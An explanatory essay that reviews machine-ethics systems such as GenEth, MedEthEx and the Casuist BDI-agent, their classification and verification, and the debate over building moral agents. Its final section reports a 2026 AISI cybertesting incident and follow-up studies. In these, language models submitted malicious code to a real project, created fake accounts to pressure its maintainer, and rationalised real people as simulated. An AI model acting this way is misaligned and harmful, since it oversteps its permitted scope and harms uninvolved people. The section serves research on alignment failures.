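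GenEth learned a rule with five clauses from six cases. Under one clause, an action is preferable if it does better on the speed limit and is at most one point worse on imminent harm. This clause applies to the speeding driver, so the car takes control. If the driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital, taking control would be two points worse on imminent harm, so the car leaves the driver alone.

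Under another clause, any action that does better at staying in lane is preferable, whatever else happens. If someone is standing in the road, the driver hasn't reacted, and the car could take over and steer into the next lane, then taking control satisfies the clause about preventing harm, and doing nothing satisfies the clause about staying in lane. When the rule makes each action preferable to the other, GenEth treats them as equally good, so it wouldn't favor swerving over hitting the person. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that a rule from so few cases can't cover every interaction between duties, and they expect further cases to refine it. However, it is hard to know which cases are missing before the car encounters one.

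Unlike MedEthEx, GenEth was compared with ethicists. Anderson and Anderson wrote 28 multiple-choice questions in four areas: reminding patients to take medication, reconsidering a refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists answered all the questions, and 123 of their 140 answers (88%) matched GenEth's. Most of the ethicists agreed with GenEth on every question.

The figure overstates how well GenEth handles new cases. About 60% of the questions came from its training cases, where the program is bound to return the verdict it was given, so those questions measure whether other ethicists share the opinions of the person who trained it. One of the five ethicists was also the project's own, and agreed with GenEth all 28 times. Without that person's answers, the score is 95 out of 112, or 85%. This is still good evidence that ethicists agree about many ordinary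 cases, which the whole approach depends on. The most disputed area was whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment, which is the dilemma MedEthEx handles.

### The robot of 2010

Cervantes and colleagues attribute a 2010 robot demonstration to GenEth. Anderson and Anderson (2010), in *Robot be good*, describe the robot, a Nao that reminds patients to take their medication, but they never mention GenEth, which they published four years later. They call the planned full version of the robot EthEl, short for "ethical elder care robot". A blog post from the same month, Moral Machines' *machine ethics in scientific american* (2010), also identifies the Nao as the first robotic version of the EthEl work. The most likely explanation for the error is that the Andersons later used GenEth to develop a principle for another Nao project.

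The robot's rule closely resembles the one in MedEthEx, but its scores change with time. The robot challenges the patient's decision if accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. A supervisor, usually a doctor, enters when the dose is due, how much harm could come from missing it, and how long that harm would take to develop, along with the same details for the benefit of taking it. Early on, respect for autonomy outweighs the small risk, so the robot leaves the patient alone. As the risk grows, it comes to outweigh autonomy, and the robot issues a reminder. It emails the supervisor only once the patient could come to harm or lose a considerable benefit.

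### Bottom-up or hybrid?

MedEthEx and GenEth both use inductive logic programming to learn from ethicists' cases, but the survey classifies one as bottom-up and the other as hybrid. The best argument for classifying them differently is that MedEthEx gets its duties from a textbook before training starts, which would make it the hybrid, while GenEth builds up its list of duties as cases come in.

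But GenEth has a good deal of theory built in too. It assumes that the right action depends only on how far each option satisfies or violates a set of duties, and that any duty can give way to others. This is Ross's view of ethics without his specific list of duties. A strict utilitarian or a strict Kantian would reject these assumptions regardless of the cases. Both programs combine that structure with learned clauses, so "hybrid" describes both.

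Other authors have classified the same work differently. A 2021 paper calls both MedEthEx and W.D. bottom-up, while some critics describe the Andersons' whole approach as top-down. These labels are all defensible because they describe different stages of a program's development and use. In *Robot be good*, Anderson and Anderson explain that learning happens while they design the software, and that they then write the finished principle into the robot. The design stage is bottom-up because the rule is learned from cases. The robot's use is top-down because it applies a fixed rule from its designers, much as Jeremy does, and nothing a patient says or does will change that rule. A single label leaves out one of these stages, and a hospital would want to know about both.

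### The Casuist BDI-agent

Ali Reza Honarvar and Nasser Ghasem-Aghaee proposed the Casuist BDI-agent in 2009. A BDI agent is a program that chooses what to do on the basis of represented beliefs, desires and intentions. Theirs adds a memory of past cases and, unlike MedEthEx, goes on learning while in use:

1. **Retrieval.** The agent describes its current situation and searches its memory for a similar one. If it finds one, it uses the stored experience to guide its choice. If not, it acts as an ordinary BDI agent would.
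2. **Evaluation.** After acting, it scores the effects on people, organisations and other artificial agents. For each group, it works out the total net pleasure, as in the survey's formula for Jeremy. It then combines the three totals using a weight for each group.
3. **Storage.** If the experience is new, the agent saves the situation, the action and the evaluation for later use.

The weights can determine what the agent learns from an experience. Suppose a clinic's scheduling agent cancels several appointments to save money, and the totals are −2 for people, 5 for the clinic and 0 for other agents. With weights of 0.6 for people and 0.4 for organisations, the overall score is 0.8 and the agent stores the cancellations as a good decision. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the score is −0.6 and the agent stores them as a bad one.

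The Casuist BDI-agent is a hybrid under the survey's own definition, although the survey classifies it as bottom-up. Its designers chose both the utilitarian score and the weights, so the agent learns which actions do well by that standard but not the standard itself. It therefore has more top-down content than MedEthEx, which gets its verdicts from ethicists. The name is also misleading. Casuistry, as Anderson and Anderson define it, avoids principles and draws parallels with earlier cases on which people agree, whereas this agent judges its cases itself by a principle, without needing anyone to agree about them. If hedonistic utilitarianism gives the wrong answer to a case, the agent will store that answer and repeat it.

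### LIDA, the 2016 model, and Cristani and Burato's system

The remaining hybrids are more like general models of how agents make decisions than ethical advisers. LIDA, developed by Stan Franklin's group at the University of Memphis, models the mind as many processes that compete for attention, and the winner's information goes to all the others. In 2010 Wallach, Franklin and Allen described how it might make moral decisions. Quick reactions would come from feelings that the agent has learned to attach to situations. In slower deliberation, one process would propose an action and others would support it or object to it, and the agent could apply explicit moral rules at this stage.

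Tamas Madl and Franklin later used LIDA for CareBot, a care robot that exists only in simulation. They kept its range of tasks narrow so that they could start with a few moral requirements and add others as needed. This is a sensible way to build a care robot, but success on a few tasks does little to test LIDA's much broader theory of how the mind works.

Cervantes and colleagues classify LIDA as a hybrid with an "empirical" criterion, a pairing their taxonomy doesn't include. They probably wanted to record where LIDA's ethics comes from and had no other column for it.

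Several of the survey's authors published their own model in 2016. It evaluates an agent's options separately by the agent's preferences, its good and bad past experiences, its ethical rules and its current emotional state. The agent learns from experience but is given its rules, so the hybrid label fits this model better than it fits most systems in the survey. The harder issue is what happens when the four evaluations disagree. An agent that breaks a rule because of a bad mood may be a realistic model of a person, but few people would want to use such an agent in a hospital.

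Cristani and Burato (2009) look for approximate solutions to moral dilemmas in a system of several agents. Whether their system is a hybrid depends on whether anything in it learns. To count as a hybrid, an agent would have to keep something from its exchanges with other agents and judge later cases differently because of it. If it consults another agent, accepts a compromise and then faces the next dilemma with the same rules and preferences, its designers still supplied all of its ethics and the system is top-down. Having several agents doesn't guarantee learning, and neither does looking for approximate answers, since a program can approximate with fixed rules.

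## What the survey found unsolved, and how that stands in 2026

Cervantes and colleagues list moral dilemmas among the problems that artificial moral agents have yet to overcome, and they distinguish two kinds. In an obligation dilemma, an agent has a duty to do each of several things but can do only one. In a prohibition dilemma, the agent's rules forbid everything it could do.

One of the survey's examples is a health monitor whose patient wants no alarm raised. The monitor faces an obligation dilemma because it ought to both protect the patient and respect the patient's wishes. Another example is a care robot asked to strike a thief. Striking would injure a person, but if the thief is threatening the owner, doing nothing would let the owner come to harm. A robot whose rules forbid both faces a prohibition dilemma.

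The two kinds overlap. A duty to raise the alarm forbids the monitor from staying silent, and a duty to stay silent forbids it from raising the alarm, so a monitor with both duties has no permitted option. But an agent's rules can also forbid every option without requiring any of them. An agent can sometimes meet conflicting obligations one after the other. For example, a monitor that stays silent now can still raise the alarm in ten minutes. When every option is forbidden, the agent instead needs a ranking of how wrong each option is.

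Some of the eleven systems would respond to these cases without solving them. Briggs and Scheutz's robot could refuse to strike the thief, but its safety principle doesn't cover harm from inaction. The Andersons' medication robot comes closer to handling the monitor's case, but it needs a supervisor to estimate the possible harm.

Cervantes and colleagues argue that a machine cannot always hand the decision to a human, because some choices must be made within seconds. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, adds that human supervision may not scale. After a large accident, for example, waiting for people to make every decision could slow the rescue. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, point out that a machine also makes a choice when it waits.

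None of this shows that a machine would use those seconds well. Cervantes and colleagues describe the existing agents as early prototypes, tested in simple, controlled settings and far from replacing human judgment in surprising or ambiguous cases. Winfield's rescue robot, for example, often failed when it had to save two robots instead of one.

### What a proof can establish

Formal verification can cover every situation within a mathematical description of the agent, whereas testing covers only the situations someone thought to try. The survey lists three methods of formal verification.

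- **Mermet and Simon's framework.** Bruno Mermet and Gaële Simon express an agent's behaviour and its ethical rules in logic. The task is then to prove that the behaviour always satisfies the rules.
- **The Athena theorem prover.** Athena is a general-purpose program for writing and checking proofs. Konstantine Arkoudas and colleagues used it with deontic logic, which has symbols for "obligatory" and "permitted". The idea is that a robot should act only if it can prove that the action is permitted.
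- **Model checking.** A model checker takes a simplified model of an agent and its surroundings and examines every state they can reach. Louise Dennis and colleagues applied this method to an autonomous aircraft. As Nallur describes it, they verified that the aircraft always selects a plan that raises no ethical concerns or, failing that, the fewest.

Dilemmas are a problem for the logical methods. Nallur reports that researchers who built a rule-based "governor" in formal logic found it hard to guarantee behaviour when rules or situations contained even simple contradictions. In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so a prover with two conflicting duties could prove that any action is permitted.

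Nallur also objects that Dennis and colleagues' method assumes a single foreseen context and a single applicable plan. The objection about context is serious for any robot used outside the laboratory, but the one about plans is harder to accept, because the method selects the plan with the fewest concerns, which requires at least two plans.

The health monitor shows what a model checker does. Suppose the model contains three yes-or-no facts, which give eight possible states: whether the reading is dangerous, whether the patient has asked for no alarm, and whether the phone line works. The designers want every dangerous reading to bring help, so they program the monitor to phone a nurse each time. The checker finds that no help comes in the two states with a dangerous reading and a dead line. The designers add a backup radio link, and the requirement now holds in all eight states.

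Another team might give the patient's wishes priority and prove that its monitor never raises an alarm against them. Both proofs would be valid, although the monitors would do opposite things when a patient in danger wants no alarm. A proof shows only that an agent follows its stated rules, not that the rules are right. Tolmeijer and colleagues note that this kind of evaluation assumes a correct and widely accepted specification, which people facing a dilemma lack. The proofs also depend on the accuracy of the model. If a loose sensor reports a normal pulse for a dying patient, the monitor will stay silent without violating anything the designers proved.

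Verification can still catch serious mistakes. Nallur warns that a small typing error could reverse the priorities of the robot that Vanderelst and Winfield programmed with Asimov's laws. Checking the program against a separately written specification could expose such an error.

*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) explains that top-down systems are generally easier to verify than bottom-up ones, because programmers have long experience verifying symbolic reasoning. The same verification techniques work for a hybrid system that learns explicit rules. Verifying a purely bottom-up system yields only probabilistic results, which rest on strong assumptions.

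MedEthEx learned explicit rules, so anyone can check them. Each of its three duty differentials runs from −4 to 4, which gives 729 combinations. In 151 of these, about one in five, the four clauses imply that each action is preferable to the other. One of the 151 is harmless because the actions score the same on every duty. The other 150 are conflicts. The designers could have found them by exhaustive search before anyone used the program on a new kind of dilemma, although the search would not have shown which action to prefer.

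### Whether to build moral agents at all

Cervantes and colleagues decline to join the dispute over whether anyone should build artificial moral agents, but they come close to taking a side when they conclude that ethical mechanisms for machines are "an actual need".

Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins had already challenged that view in the same journal. They examine the reasons machine ethicists give for building such agents, including preventing harm, winning public trust, reasoning better than humans, and learning more about human morality. They find these reasons inadequate and argue that commercial development should stop until machine ethicists give better ones. To prevent harm, they argue, a machine in a morally charged setting needs to be safe, which doesn't require moral reasoning.

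Machine ethicists answered in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019). One argument in the collection is that the critics' objections apply to full moral agents, which bear responsibility for what they do, whereas engineers need only a machine that can choose between options under constraints that people regard as moral. Such machines would be "morally sensitive autonomous tools", and the morality would belong entirely to the people who make and judge them. This defence relies on a definition of moral agency that covers thermostats, and its proponents concede that this may seem too broad. Ben Byford, another participant, suggests that people working on these agents might create a new morality or discover a truer one, which is close to the hope of learning about morality that van Wynsberghe and Robbins had rejected.

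The survey defines an artificial moral agent just as broadly, which makes "an actual need" ambiguous. If an ethical mechanism is anything that keeps a machine from doing harm, then brakes count, and van Wynsberghe and Robbins would agree that machines need them. If the term means moral reasoning, Cervantes and colleagues need an argument, and their best one is that some decisions must be made within seconds. But designers can settle many urgent cases in advance, for instance by making a car brake whenever someone steps in front of it. Moral reasoning adds something only when the designers didn't foresee the case and no human has time to intervene.

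Critics could answer that machines should stay out of places where such cases arise. Tolmeijer and colleagues reply that keeping autonomous cars off the road would allow accidents that the cars could prevent. They also discuss a compromise, in which a machine summarises information or suggests an action and a human decides. This suits a hospital ward better than a car about to crash, because the human needs time to consider the suggestion.

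### What other surveys found

Tolmeijer and colleagues offer a useful check on the survey because they cover far more material and state how they selected it. They searched eight databases, found 706 results, and selected 37 using published criteria. Following up related work brought the total to 49 papers on 48 machines. Two philosophers and a computer scientist classified the ethical theory in each paper. The team then sent a draft to 45 researchers whose systems had been classified. Of the 18 who replied, 12 proposed changes, most of them minor.

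Nine of the survey's eleven systems also appear in Tolmeijer and colleagues' review, which uses the same three labels for design. The two teams agree on only five of the nine:

| System | Cervantes and colleagues | Tolmeijer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Jeremy, MoralDM, consequence engine | Top-down | Top-down |
| LIDA | Hybrid | Hybrid |
| MedEthEx and GenEth | One bottom-up, one hybrid | Both hybrid |
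| W.D. | Top-down | Hybrid |
| Casuist BDI-agent | Bottom-up | Hybrid |
| The 2016 model | Hybrid | Top-down |

The disagreement over the 2016 model probably arises because the labels don't specify how much learning makes an agent a hybrid. Several of the survey's authors built that model, so they can't have misread an unfamiliar system. Tolmeijer and colleagues also classify W.D. as deontological, whereas the survey classifies it as utilitarian, and they list Jeremy's technique as optimisation, with no learning.

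The two reviews agree on the state of the field. Tolmeijer and colleagues found that over half of the papers included only an informal evaluation or none, and that the rest used tests or proofs in about equal numbers. Few authors released their code. The survey's conclusion that these systems are early prototypes therefore holds for a much larger sample than the eleven it covered.

Tolmeijer and colleagues explain more fully than Cervantes and colleagues why testing is difficult. The field has no benchmarks and no consensus on what the correct output is. Public opinion is a poor standard because it can be wrong even when nearly everyone agrees, as it once was about slavery in much of the world. Experts disagree on fundamental questions, and the law doesn't cover most everyday ones, including most lies. The team still doesn't consider testing hopeless, because people agree about a great many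 ordinary cases. It recommends collecting typical cases in each domain, with answers that experts in that domain accept.

Nallur, who arranges the field by programming technique, reports that many researchers validate a system by giving it a famous dilemma and counting a particular resolution as success. Such dilemmas are famous largely because thoughtful people resolve them differently, so passing mainly shows that the program's answer matches that of whoever set the test. Nallur sees no substitute for careful and expensive experiments, and suggests developing ethics for particular domains as a step towards ethical machines.

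*Computational Machine Ethics*, a later survey by Zhong, Song and colleagues in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, also classifies the field from a more technical perspective. The 2020 survey's taxonomy competes with these more detailed schemes. A later paper on how artificial moral agents might affect society quotes Cervantes and colleagues' definition of such an agent word for word.

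### Language models

The survey predates the spread of language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and can now carry out long tasks with software tools. People had to encode dilemmas for Jeremy and MoralDM, but a language model can read a dilemma described in ordinary words and discuss it.

Under the survey's definitions, most such models would be hybrids, because they learn from text and their developers then train them towards chosen standards of conduct. But unlike MedEthEx, they don't produce a short list of clauses that someone could check, so verifying them is more like verifying a purely bottom-up system. Calling them "hybrid" therefore doesn't mean that part of their ethics is open to inspection.

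An accident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, provides evidence on how these models behave. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes a July 2026 cybersecurity test in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards used in Anthropic's general-release models were off. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the test and affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI reports that no real-world harm resulted.

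During the attack, the model had described its targets as "personas" belonging to the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether better information would have stopped it:

1. They took the summary of earlier work from which the model would continue its task, at the point just before it submitted the malicious code.
2. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, or that the model was on the real internet.
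3. They let the model resume the task with simulated tools, so that nothing it did reached the internet.
4. Separately, they asked it directly about the maintainer and about what the test allowed.

After about four additions, the model usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds, but even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

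The explicit ban worked much better than giving the model the facts that made the ban necessary, but it still failed in 12% of runs. The model could state the right judgment when asked, but rarely acted on it unless told to. Järviniemi and colleagues note that such instructions would normally appear in the user's request or the model's standing instructions, so the 12% failure rate may not apply there.

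This gap is a problem for the way researchers tested the older systems. GenEth's answer about which action is right reveals the principle a robot using it would apply, because the same rule produces both the answer and the action. A language model has no such rule connecting its answer to a question with its next step in a task. A high score on a set of moral questions, like the one the Andersons gave GenEth, would therefore be weak evidence of how the model acts during a task.

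The model's written reasoning suggests why the gap arose. The model inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, but a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think it probably comes from training that favours finishing tasks. They concede that their evidence for this cause is indirect, and that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determines its behaviour.

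Mythos 5 was an extreme case but not the only one. Six of the seven models in a comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between what the models said and what they did was clear in just three. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and each of the other six models in 8% or fewer.

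The low figures are hard to interpret. Anthropic's newer models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that their conduct was being tested. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver the code, but the main reasons it gave were practical obstacles, not harm. GPT-6 Astra's figure is uncertain because in 89% of its runs it said that its tool results were fabricated.

All these experiments involve cybersecurity tasks, so they can't show how often a model would act this way in a hospital or a home. They do support the survey's doubts about ambiguous cases. The model had to decide whether a person was real, and it repeatedly chose the answer that let it continue. Some models have also said during ordinary use that they were in a simulation. This is one reason Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators not to dismiss bad conduct just because a model thought nobody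 real was involved.
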